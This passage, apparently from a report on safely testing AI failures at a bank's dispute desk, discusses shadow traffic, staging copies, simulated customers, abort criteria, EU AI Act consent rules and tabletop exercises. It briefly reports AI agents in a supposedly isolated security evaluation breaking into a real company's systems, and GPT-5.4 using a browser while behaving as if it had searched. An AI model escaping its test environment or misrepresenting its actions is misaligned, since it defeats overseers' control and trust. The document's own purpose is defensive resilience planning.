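Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live service, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. A shadow path with slightly different settings from the live service can therefore give badly wrong estimates of how often rare faults occur.

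Hospitals run medical AI the same way and call it a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. It had scored 0.90 on older data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.50 on current patients, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. A test on stored cases alone would have missed this drop. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

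Hiding the AI's output also prevents a test from showing how people respond to it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, British radiologists could not see the AI's findings, which eliminated any risk that they would defer to it but also meant the trial could not measure whether they would. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials, which overwhelmingly reported measures of the model's accuracy.

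### What a staging copy leaves out

A staging copy can run the desk's real code, and the organisers can break it as often as they like, but it lacks what accumulates in a live service. Google notes that artificial traffic exercises most of the code but few of the states a system can be in, such as a full cache or a half-finished session. Artificial traffic can also be dangerous if the copy isn't fully separate from live systems, since a test of a billing system might charge real cards.

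Replaying recorded traffic can reproduce a model server's workload more closely than having AI agents redo the same tasks. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared the two methods. The 95th-percentile input length stayed within a factor of 1.18 of the original in replays, but differed by a factor of up to 4.98 when agents did the tasks afresh. The servers also managed only about 60% as much throughput with sessions recorded on the model about to be deployed as with public recordings. A bank that tested its backup with public recordings could therefore think it had far more capacity than it did.

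Recorded traffic does not reproduce the conditions staff normally work under. Reviewers in a two-hour session on the staging copy are fresh, have no real queue waiting and know that no customer will suffer. The session can show whether they are able to recognise a wrong limit, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would notice one in the tenth hour of an ordinary shift.

### Customers played by language models

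A staging copy needs customer messages, and a language model can play thousands of customers cheaply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well this works by having 451 people, then 31 language models, play the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks. The service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The models gave more information at once than the people did and were less accusatory. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

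Zhou and colleagues also scored the resemblance from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at the role. In a small trial, telling one model how real customers behave lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6, because some of its habits became less human even as others became more so.

Simulated customers can make some tasks look harder for an agent than they are and others look easier. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that on tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap between simulated and real results was 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English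 and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English, so a simulation can also hide which customers a service fails.

The most relevant result for the dispute desk is that simulated users can vary very little. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people to decide what care they needed in invented medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Those with a chatbot chose correctly in under 44.2% of cases, compared with 57.3% for simulated patients. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the ten simulated patients were either all correct or all incorrect. The chatbots date from 2024, but if newer simulators are similarly uniform, a wrong deadline might make either all or none of the desk's simulated customers give up.

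Simulated customers are good enough for generating traffic and varied wording, but they give poor estimates of complaint rates and of the share of people who abandon a claim. Zhou and colleagues suggest running most tasks with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set. The bank could pay 100 people to play customers who receive the 60-day answer. This would estimate the share who give up to within about ten percentage points, though the participants would have no money at stake.

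### A twin contains its builders' guesses

The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual model that is updated with data from its real counterpart, can make predictions and informs decisions. Two-way interaction between the model and its counterpart is central to the definition, so a staging copy that gets a fresh database every night is not a twin. A twin of the dispute desk might take in each hour's traffic, delays and reviewer workload, and predict how long the queue would get if the model stopped.

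The two-way link is a hazard in an exercise. If the twin can change the real desk's settings, its response to an invented failure could switch real customers to the backup. The organisers should cut the link from the twin to the desk and keep the one that brings in data.

A twin can also represent events that the bank cannot cause, such as hundreds of companies switching to the same backup provider at once. But the builders have to guess how those companies would behave, and the answers to simpler questions also depend on such guesses. Suppose the desk starts to quote 60 days to a random share of customers, and staff stop the model once a reviewer catches an error. Reviewers read one conversation in 50. If they catch a share *c* of the errors they read, the desk misinforms 50/*c* customers on average before staff stop the model, however common the fault is.

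Based on the planted errors, the estimated catch rate is between 49% and 85%, which gives 59 to 102 misinformed customers. If 10% to 40% of them abandon a valid claim, between 6 and 41 customers are harmed. A twin set to a 70% catch rate and a 25% abandonment rate would give a single figure of 18, without showing that the abandonment rate was a guess. The organisers should run the twin with the most and least favourable values and report the range.

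### Personal data in copied requests

Dispute messages contain personal data such as names, purchases and sometimes the reason for a divorce. In the leading EU case on test data, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the company left the data there for almost a year and a half, which led directly to a breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints. In *Case C-77/21* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may copy personal data for testing if this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but may not keep the copy for longer than the tests require.

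The bank should therefore set a deletion date before it copies the first request. If the stand-in model comes from a different provider, the copies also go to a company that would not otherwise receive the customers' data, and the bank needs an agreement that covers the transfer.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations whose users had allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and automatically removed identifying details. They excluded business customers and conversations with attachments, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. Removing details can also spoil a test, because the desk's model cannot apply a time limit without dates. The bank can instead shift every date in a conversation, including the current one, by the same number of days.

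### The same fault in all three settings

Suppose the bank repeats its game-day faults, in which the main model fails on 30% of calls and the backup uses old rules with a 60-day limit.

| Question | Shadow traffic | Staging copy | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fallback start? | Yes or no, under real traffic, if the second path has its own switching software | Yes or no, if the settings match the live desk's | Only repeats what the builders programmed |
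| Does monitoring notice? | Shows whether copies of the alarms would go off | Shows the same for scripted traffic, and whether the alert reaches anyone | Predicts it from assumed thresholds |
| Do reviewers notice? | No answer, since they never see the replies | Shows whether alert reviewers can | No answer; the catch rate is an input |
| Do customers come to harm? | Counts those who would have read a wrong limit | Hints from people who play customers | An estimate as good as the assumed abandonment rate |

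*From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing*, a 2026 industry report, gives a real example of the first row. A new routing program logged which provider it would have chosen while the old program stayed in control. In two incidents, the old program kept sending requests to a failing provider when the new one would have switched. The report presents these incidents as illustrations, and they do not show that the second provider would have handled the extra traffic. If the bank copies all its traffic to the backup, it can at least check that the backup can carry the desk's own load.

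### When to move to the live service

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an order for introducing AI into safety-critical systems: tests on stored cases, a simulator, replay on a digital twin, shadow traffic, a small live trial, and then full use. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) also puts shadow traffic between offline checks and a small live trial, because shadow traffic has real prompt lengths and workloads. Both papers describe releasing software that is supposed to work. Good results at every earlier stage do not make an injected fault harmless, because it is designed to fail.

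The bank should run a live test only if results from a safer setting show that the protection works and the remaining question can't be answered without the live service. If the fallback and the off switch both work in all of 300 automated runs on the staging copy, the chance that either fails in a given run is probably below 1%, provided the copy matches the live desk. At five minutes a run, this takes about a day. Shadow traffic should then give the same result with real requests. If the two disagree, as the stored and current cases did for the kidney model, the organisers should find out why before they go further.

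They also need to recalculate the error rates that the alarms will measure, because a live test affects fewer customers. In Google's example, a fault causes errors in 20% of requests but reaches only 5% of users. An alarm that monitors the whole service would measure an error rate of 1%, so it may not go off in the live test even if it went off every time on the staging copy.

A brief run of server errors can meet these conditions, since only a test on the live desk can show whether the alert reaches the engineer on duty. The 60-day limit cannot meet them, because no fallback catches it.

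## Limiting harm when faults reach real customers

A brief run of server errors on the live desk reaches some real customers, and if the fallback fails, they notice before anyone else. Before the exercise, the organisers therefore limit the blast radius, which is the set of users, transactions and systems that an injected fault can affect. They also set an abort criterion, a condition that ends the injection as soon as it is met.

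The blast radius covers everything the fault can affect, which is usually more than the organisers intend. If a proxy alters the time limit for 2% of customers, the blast radius includes those customers, their disputes, the case notes that store the wrong limit, and any other service that reads those notes. An abort criterion needs a measurement, a threshold, and a person or program that acts on it, all of which are missing from "We will stop if it goes badly."

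### How a simulated attack reached a live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass attack on North America. Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow moved to the live warning display. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of work that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

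Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers at other command posts saw within a minute that the data did not fit a real attack, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. This independent source of data kept the response from escalating further. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false, as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown report in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

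The first remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate building with its own computers, at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Separation is the better protection because it doesn't depend on people remembering a rule.

In June 1980, NORAD caused a second false alert by deliberately reproducing the fault behind the first. On 3 June, a faulty chip had put 2s in place of zeros in the messages NORAD constantly sent to check its lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning. Three days later, engineers ran the live system in the same configuration to find the cause. The error returned, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's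 Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). NORAD then gave the line checks a different format from attack warnings.

In July 2026, AI agents in a supposedly isolated security evaluation broke into a real company's systems. Before a bank relies on its test copy being isolated, it should therefore check that the copy cannot reach live payment tools.

### Controls before the fault starts

The organisers should start by excluding actions that the bank cannot undo. At the dispute desk, these include closing an account and reporting a customer for suspected fraud. The tools for these actions should refuse any request from an affected conversation or pass it to a member of staff.

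The organisers should also exclude some customers, such as those the bank has recorded as ill, bereaved or in financial difficulty. These records are always incomplete, so the organisers should also choose disputes in which the fault does little damage. A customer who paid ten days ago and is told that the limit is 60 days still has 50 days left, but the same answer may end the claim of a customer who paid 75 days ago.

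The next safeguard is to cap the share of customers affected and how long the fault lasts. The desk handles 1,000 conversations an hour, so altering 2% of them for 30 minutes exposes ten customers. The proxy should enforce both caps itself. It can also require fresh permission from the organisers' computer every minute and stop injecting if none arrives, so that a broken connection ends the fault.

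The organisers then have to confirm that the off-switch works. Many banks may not have one. The figure in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) comes from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. The bank should time its switch on the live desk while the proxy is passing everything through unchanged. If the switch takes 40 seconds, a fault in 2% of conversations will probably reach no more customers in that time, but a fault that had spread to every conversation would reach another 11.

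### Setting a stop threshold

Amazon's Fault Injection Service can enforce an abort criterion in software. According to AWS, its experiment templates can include stop conditions as well as targets and faults. Users can select targets by tag, but the tags are attached to servers and programs, so the bank still needs its own proxy to select or exclude customers.

A stop condition is an alarm that ends the experiment. The user first defines the steady state in business or technical terms, then sets the alarm to go off when performance becomes unacceptable. AWS gives delay, processor load and the number of retries as example measures. Nobody can resume a stopped experiment, so the organisers have to start a new one, which is a good time to ask what went wrong. The AWS service also accepts "none" as a stop condition, and a bank should forbid that setting on live systems.

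Suppose the desk normally shows an error message in 1% of conversations. The organisers make the main model fail in 2% of conversations for 30 minutes and expect the backup to answer instead. Even if the backup failed every time, the error rate for the whole desk would rise only to about 3%, so the alarm should measure the affected group separately, as Netflix's automatic stop does.

That group has only ten conversations, so a count of error messages works better than a percentage as the stopping rule. Stopping at the first error message would end about 10% of healthy tests by chance, while stopping at the second would end only 0.4%. If the backup were completely broken, the two-error rule would stop the test after two customers, roughly six minutes in.

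Stopping the fault does not repair the damage it has already done. Since 2021 the service's experiments have also been able to run automated runbooks, which are scripted administrative steps (AWS (2021)). A bank could use one to start its restoration procedure.

### Chernobyl as a test

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was undergoing a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until backup generators took over. The plan called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts, but power dropped to 30 megawatts during the preparations. The operators could raise it only to about 200, where the reactor was highly unstable, but they began the test anyway.

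The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the agency's safety advisers, criticises the staff because they "did not stop and think" and changed the test conditions on the spot. The advisers had earlier believed that a rule prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts, but they learned that there was none, though they think there should have been. An abort criterion therefore has to cover the starting conditions as well as what happens later. If the desk's error rate is already unusual at 09:55, a test planned for 10:00 should not begin.

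The operators also lacked a timely measurement of how far the reactor's control rods were inserted, which partly determined its safety. The computer that calculated this margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle, so the operator probably did not know the value during the critical part of the test. At the dispute desk, an accuracy score that took 15 minutes to calculate would arrive halfway through a 30-minute fault.

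Even the emergency shutdown was dangerous. The rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and a design flaw meant they at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. The advisers think this probably made the surge destructive, although they are not certain what started it. Engineers had found the flaw at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

A bank's off-switch can also make matters worse. Suppose it moves every customer to a backup model that has the old rules with the 60-day limit, as in the game day. An error that affected 2% of customers would then affect all of them. A timing test would not reveal this, so the organisers should also read the desk's answers after the switch.

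### Why wrong answers set off no alarm

Changing "120 days" to "60 days" produces no error messages, so the stop condition that counts them never triggers, and all ten customers get the wrong deadline. Complaints are little help, because customers who believe the answer have no reason to complain.

Reviewers might raise the alarm, but if they read one conversation in 50 and catch 70% of the errors they see, there is an 87% chance that they will miss all ten errors. At this fault rate, they would take about three and a half hours on average to catch the first error, and the test lasts 30 minutes.

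The bank could have a program search outgoing replies for the wrong limit. But a program that can recognise this error can also block it, so no customer needs to see it. Such a search is not possible for a stand-in model, because nobody knows its errors beforehand.

The organisers can count exposures instead of waiting for signs of harm. The proxy makes the alterations, so it can immediately apply an abort criterion such as "stop after ten altered answers". This limits how many people the fault can harm, but it doesn't show whether any of them were harmed.

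A better approach is to keep the wrong answers from customers. The table compares the options for ten altered answers.

| Remedy | Customers who get a wrong answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the usual review of one conversation in 50 | Nearly all ten | The signal comes too late |
| Hold each altered answer until a reviewer clears it | About three, at a 70% catch rate | Customers wait, and the reviewer may clear a wrong answer |
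| Hold it until an organiser with the log replaces it | None, unless the organiser slips | Customers wait |
| Alter only the copy on the reviewer's screen | None, unless the software sends the wrong copy | Nothing after the review is tested |
| Send it and correct it within the hour | All ten, for a while | Some customers act first or never read the correction |

Holding answers before they reach customers works only if the person who makes the final decision knows which ones are wrong. The reviewer can judge the altered answer first, and then an organiser replaces it with the original, whatever the reviewer decided. If nobody acts within a few minutes, the software should send the original.

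At 2%, an altered answer arrives about every three minutes, so one organiser who spends two minutes on each can keep up. At 16%, 160 would arrive each hour, and the bank would need six organisers. Customers also notice the wait, so the bank should hold some unaltered answers for the same length of time. Otherwise, it may blame the fault when customers leave because of the delay.

For a test of the reviewers alone, planted errors on their screens remain the better choice.

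### How little ten customers can show

Suppose the bank does send ten wrong answers and none of the ten customers comes to harm. The highest harm rate *u* that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − u)¹⁰ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about one customer in four. If it were 10%, a test with ten customers would still find no harm 35% of the time.

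| Customers exposed, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies if the bank holds the answers for its reviewers and only three get through. Holding the answers reduces the harm, but it also removes most of the information. To bring the bound down to 1%, the bank would have to repeat the ten-customer test 30 times.

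The bound matters because a real failure would be much larger. If 16% of the desk's 12,000 daily conversations gave the wrong limit, 1,920 customers would receive it. The ten-customer result does not show whether a day's conversations would harm nobody or about 500 people.

Even these figures depend on the bank being able to find out who was harmed. To be sure that a customer had given up a claim, the bank would have to wait until the real deadline. It should correct the error long before then, but after that it can no longer observe what the customer would have done. Paying people to play customers on the staging copy is a better way to estimate how many would give up a claim.

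### Restoring the service and removing the wrong text

Once the fault ends, an organiser should start new conversations and confirm that the desk quotes 120 days. Conversations that began during the test still have the wrong limit in their history, so the software should restart each one with a corrected history.

The bank should then contact every customer on the proxy's log, preferably the same day and through a channel the customer already trusts. The message should give the correct limit, say that the bank caused the error in a test, and offer to reopen any claim the customer dropped. If a customer missed a deadline because of the test, the bank should treat the claim as on time. Staff should write the message and agree on compensation before the test, because negotiating these afterwards would delay the correction.

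The wrong text may also have spread to places that no customer sees.

| Where the text may remain | What it could do later | What the organisers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and conversation memory | Reach customers who were not in the test | Clear both before the service returns to normal |
| Case notes | Mislead staff who pick up the dispute | Correct the note and record why |
| Ordinary logs and quality reports | Distort error rates and complaint figures | Exclude the affected conversations |
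| The model provider's records | Remain outside the bank's control | Agree on deletion in advance |
| Data for training or evaluating models | Teach a later model the wrong limit | Pause exports on the day and remove the conversations |

The organisers should find the affected records by conversation number, because searching for "60 days" would miss a summary where a model wrote "two months". They should keep the proxy's log, because a customer or regulator may later ask what happened. Deleting a file will not undo any training a model has already done on the wrong text, so the export has to stop before the test begins.

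### Consent and the law

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test high-risk AI systems on real people in real-world conditions, but it only covers testing before the systems are put on the market or into service. The provider needs a test plan and the approval of a national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to another six.

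The EU AI Act also requires protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. Participants in a test must give informed consent beforehand. Under Article 61, the provider must tell them the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to have the AI's decisions reversed or disregarded. They can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. A sentence in a bank's account terms about "testing our systems" would fall well short of these requirements.

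A 2026 amendment widened the scope of these tests. Article 60 had covered only a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. It now also covers AI in some products with their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for a further group of products (EUR-Lex). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new provisions. The amendment kept the consent requirement.

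These articles probably do not cover a planted fault at the dispute desk. Handling card disputes does not appear to be on the high-risk list, and the desk is already in service. The Act also defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The bank instead wants to know how its staff and software respond to a failure.

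The answer could change for a high-risk system that has not yet launched. The EU AI Act requires such systems to withstand errors and faults, so a provider that injected faults during a trial with real people could reasonably be seen as checking compliance. It would then need the plan, the approval and the consent. Describing the trial as research would not exempt it, because the Act's exemption for research and pre-launch testing explicitly excludes real-world tests.

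If a live fault falls outside Article 60, the bank does not have to follow that article's procedure, but the EU's consumer-protection laws still apply under Article 2 of the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Those laws generally prohibit businesses from giving consumers misleading information about their rights. In the UK, the financial regulator's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and a bank could hardly argue that the effects of an error it planted were unforeseeable. Lawyers should review any live test unless the bank can show that wrong answers will not reach anyone outside the bank.

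In health care, a false answer about a dose or symptom can injure a patient before anyone corrects it. Article 60 leaves existing requirements for ethical review in force, and doctors owe their patients a duty of care even during a study. A hospital that wants to test whether its staff catch such errors should plant them in the records of invented patients.

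## Live injection compared with discussion-based exercises

To keep an injected fault away from customers, a bank needs a proxy, a test copy and someone to watch the log. For a tabletop exercise it needs a meeting room and an afternoon. The argument for making the extra effort has four premises:

1. Discussion reveals only what participants already believe about their systems.
2. The important weaknesses in an AI failure lie where people's beliefs differ from what the systems and staff actually do.
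3. Injected faults resemble real ones closely enough to reveal those weaknesses.
4. The organisers can keep the added risk and cost within limits.

If all four are true, a bank that only discusses AI failures will miss serious problems it could have found at an acceptable cost.

### What people can learn by talking

In a discussion-based exercise, an engineer might say that the backup would take over if the main model failed. If everyone agrees, the discussion moves on, even if the backup's access key has expired. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier health exercises in which practice under pressure exposed errors that discussion had missed.

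A tabletop can still bring out differences in what participants believe. A supervisor may think that the duty engineer can turn off the model, while the engineer thinks a director has to approve it. The whole group can also learn something new if someone opens a contract or looks up a setting during the session. But discussion cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares and nobody thinks to check.

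### Are the important weaknesses hidden ones?

People are likely to share mistaken beliefs about AI. Both agents and people often miss silent faults, and people who miss them can be very confident. A provider can also change a model without the bank doing anything, so a correct belief may become wrong within months.

On the other hand, many organisations already know about weaknesses that they have not repaired. Skryabina and colleagues note that health exercises and real incidents keep producing the same lessons, which suggests that organisations often fail to act on them. If a bank already knows that it has no working fallback, injecting a fault would only confirm, at some expense, what its head of engineering could have confirmed by email. Live injection is therefore most useful to a bank that has already fixed the problems it knows about.

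### How closely a fault has to match the real thing

Organisers can imitate server errors and delays almost exactly, but they have few records of real wrong answers from AI models to copy. They also choose which fault to inject, so their imagination limits a live exercise much as the participants' beliefs limit a tabletop exercise. For example, the bank's organisers won't make the model mix up two customers' disputes if nobody there has thought of that fault.

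However, a fault that someone thought of in advance can still have effects that nobody expected, as when a short delay at Netflix made a program reject new work. An injected fault can also test the same safeguard as a real one even if their causes differ. For example, a reviewer has to compare the time limit with the rulebook to notice that "60 days" is wrong, whichever bug produced it.

A failed test is more informative than a successful one. Reviewers who miss a planted error that is no harder to spot than a real one would probably miss the real one too, but reviewers who catch it might still miss a real error such as a wrong refund limit.

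### How far organisers can limit the risk

A proxy can stop after ten altered answers, which limits how many customers the fault reaches but not how much each of them loses. One of the ten might give up a £5,000 claim. The controls can also fail, as NORAD's did. Tighter limits also make a test less informative.

The premise therefore holds for a separate test copy and for brief server errors on the live desk, but not for wrong answers that customers will act on. Costs are easier to control because the organisers can set a budget, but a live test can still become large. A threat-led penetration test, for example, takes months.

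### What only a tabletop can reach

In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator can ask about problems that a proxy cannot reveal, such as a contract that lets the provider replace the model at 14 days' notice, or the lack of any agreement on who would inform the regulator. Lawyers and press officers can also take part without learning how the software works. A game day can expose some of these problems, as Google's disaster tests did, but only those that the day's events happen to involve.

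A tabletop exercise can also cover a failure across a whole sector. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. In a letter published on 31 August 2026, he urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once or technology that they share, as Martin reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026). Nobody may switch off a model for every bank in a country as a test, but the banks, the provider and the central bank can meet and discuss which customers the provider would reconnect first. Their answers would be promises and guesses, but they would find out if two banks each expected to be reconnected first.

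### Studies of the two formats

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Manchester, where health services held two exercises a week apart in March 2017 to practise a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and gun attack with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the health services used the new plan.

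Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed staff who had responded to the attack. Five of the 13 respondents who had attended Elsa (38%) said the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates (86%). Eight people had attended both exercises and are counted in both groups, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Respondents | Said the tabletop helped | Said the real-time exercise helped |
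|---|---|---|
| Attended only one exercise | 2 of 5 | 19 of 20 |
| Attended both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The gap is much smaller among the eight people who attended both, and with so few it could easily be due to chance. Socrates also had advantages unrelated to its format, because its scenario included a suicide bombing and most of its respondents had hands-on roles in the response, whereas Elsa was mainly for commanders. Skryabina and colleagues had too few respondents to analyse the two formats separately.

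They nevertheless describe their results as "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. This overstates the evidence, which consists of staff's reports about themselves. Those who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training, but they did not rate their own performance in the attack significantly higher than other staff rated theirs. The interviews are more persuasive on particular points. One clinician described learning to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and doing so on the night of the attack.

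A tabletop exercise can make people feel more prepared without teaching them much. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, the average confidence of 18 trainee doctors rose from 2 to 4 out of 5 after a tabletop, but their average score on a knowledge test rose only from 63% to 64%. A bank's staff could likewise leave a tabletop more confident in a fallback that doesn't work. Some tabletops do improve knowledge. In *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, nurses scored higher on a knowledge test after the programme.

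*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* has better measurements for operations-based exercises, because assessors recorded what people did. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each held two full-scale exercises at least four months apart. Staff completed 69% of the expected actions in the first and 84% in the second, and the time needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. No pharmacy held tabletop exercises instead, so we can't tell whether the improvement required the full-scale format. Three of the four also created a disaster plan only after the first exercise, and they could have discovered that they needed one in a short discussion.

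*Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a study of 40 nursing students preparing for a bioterrorist attack. Those who trained in a simulation retained more knowledge and had better practical skills than those who attended a workshop. However, the comparison was with a workshop rather than a tabletop exercise, and students have more to learn than an experienced team.

Together, these studies modestly support the view that people learn hands-on work better by doing it. They provide much less evidence on the main claim for live injection, that it uncovers more hidden weaknesses in a system than discussion-based exercises do.

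### AI exercises in finance in late 2026

Financial authorities have begun to plan AI exercises, but mostly to prepare for attackers who use AI. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October 2026 that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop drills on AI risks, but no date was announced (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). The drills are meant to test how the financial system copes with AI-driven cyberattacks (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026).

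It is unclear how firm the plan is. The official communiqué, quoted in Radiocor's *G7*, mentions only a discussion of cyber risks from frontier AI and of ways to improve collective preparedness. Radiocor treats this as partly confirming an earlier press report about tabletop exercises.

Large American banks are planning for the "day after" an AI catastrophe, according to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026). Their plans cover how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large attack. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

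In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to conduct AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI. A financial stress test examines how firms would cope with a hypothetical crisis and can be done entirely on paper, so the committee was not necessarily asking anyone to make a model fail.

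Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, agreed on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that stress tests were valuable. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of the financial sector, and developing simulations of AI trading agents that might all buy or sell together. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, for firms to use in their own tests.

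In November, the Bank went further and said its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to simultaneous cyber incidents.

The FCA's answer was less direct. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) lists the FCA's contacts with firms, its facilities for trying out AI and its work on cyber resilience, but no AI stress test. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, adds that the FCA emphasised "live testing", a scheme in which firms try out AI that they expect to work, not a form of fault injection.

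Neither Breeden's letter nor Mills' article mentions a bank making its own AI model fail on purpose. Some banks may do so privately, since they would have little reason to publish the results. The Google engineer's design for testing a bank's conversational agent comes close, but it includes no measurements.

### Comparing the formats at the dispute desk

The table compares a tabletop exercise with three ways of injecting a fault. In a staging run, engineers inject the fault into the test copy and see how the software reacts, but no team responds. The limited live test causes server errors in 2% of real conversations for 30 minutes. The staff times are assumptions.

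| | Tabletop | Staging run | Game day on the test copy | Limited live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low for software, high for contracts and authority | High for errors and delays, lower for wrong answers | The same, with real staff under time pressure | Highest, but for one mild fault |
| What it measures | What people believe and where they disagree | What the software does | How staff and software respond together | Whether one safeguard works in service |
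| Operational risk | Almost none | Low if the copy is truly separate | Low, but staff are away from their normal work | Customers see errors if the safeguard fails |
| Staff time | 64 hours | 80 hours | 200 hours | 140 hours, after a staging run |
| Who must consent | Participants' managers | The owner of the test copy | Managers, and staff in general terms | Senior managers, after legal review |

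Customers do not appear in the last row because the live test exposes them only to a brief error, never to a wrong answer.

The staff hours break down as follows, assuming that the bank already has a proxy and a test copy. They exclude repairs.

| Format | Preparation | On the day | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 20 | 12 people × 3 hours = 36 | 8 | 64 |
| Staging run | 60 | 2 people × 4 hours = 8 | 12 | 80 |
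| Game day | 80 | 16 people × 6 hours = 96 | 24 | 200 |
| Limited live test | 100 | 6 people × 3 hours = 18 | 22 | 140 |

Most of the live test's cost comes before the fault starts, when lawyers review the plan and engineers check the off-switch. The game day is expensive mainly because it occupies 16 people for most of a day.

In disaster training, more realistic exercises usually cost more. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation* contrasts full-scale exercises, which need a lot of planning, staff and money, with more affordable tabletops. In software, repeating a live exercise can take less time than repeating a tabletop because engineers can reuse the script. If a repeat of the staging run needs five hours of preparation, it takes 25 person-hours in all. A repeat of the tabletop with ten hours of preparation takes 54, because the same 12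 people must attend for three hours. Four staging runs a year would then take 155 person-hours, and four tabletops 226.

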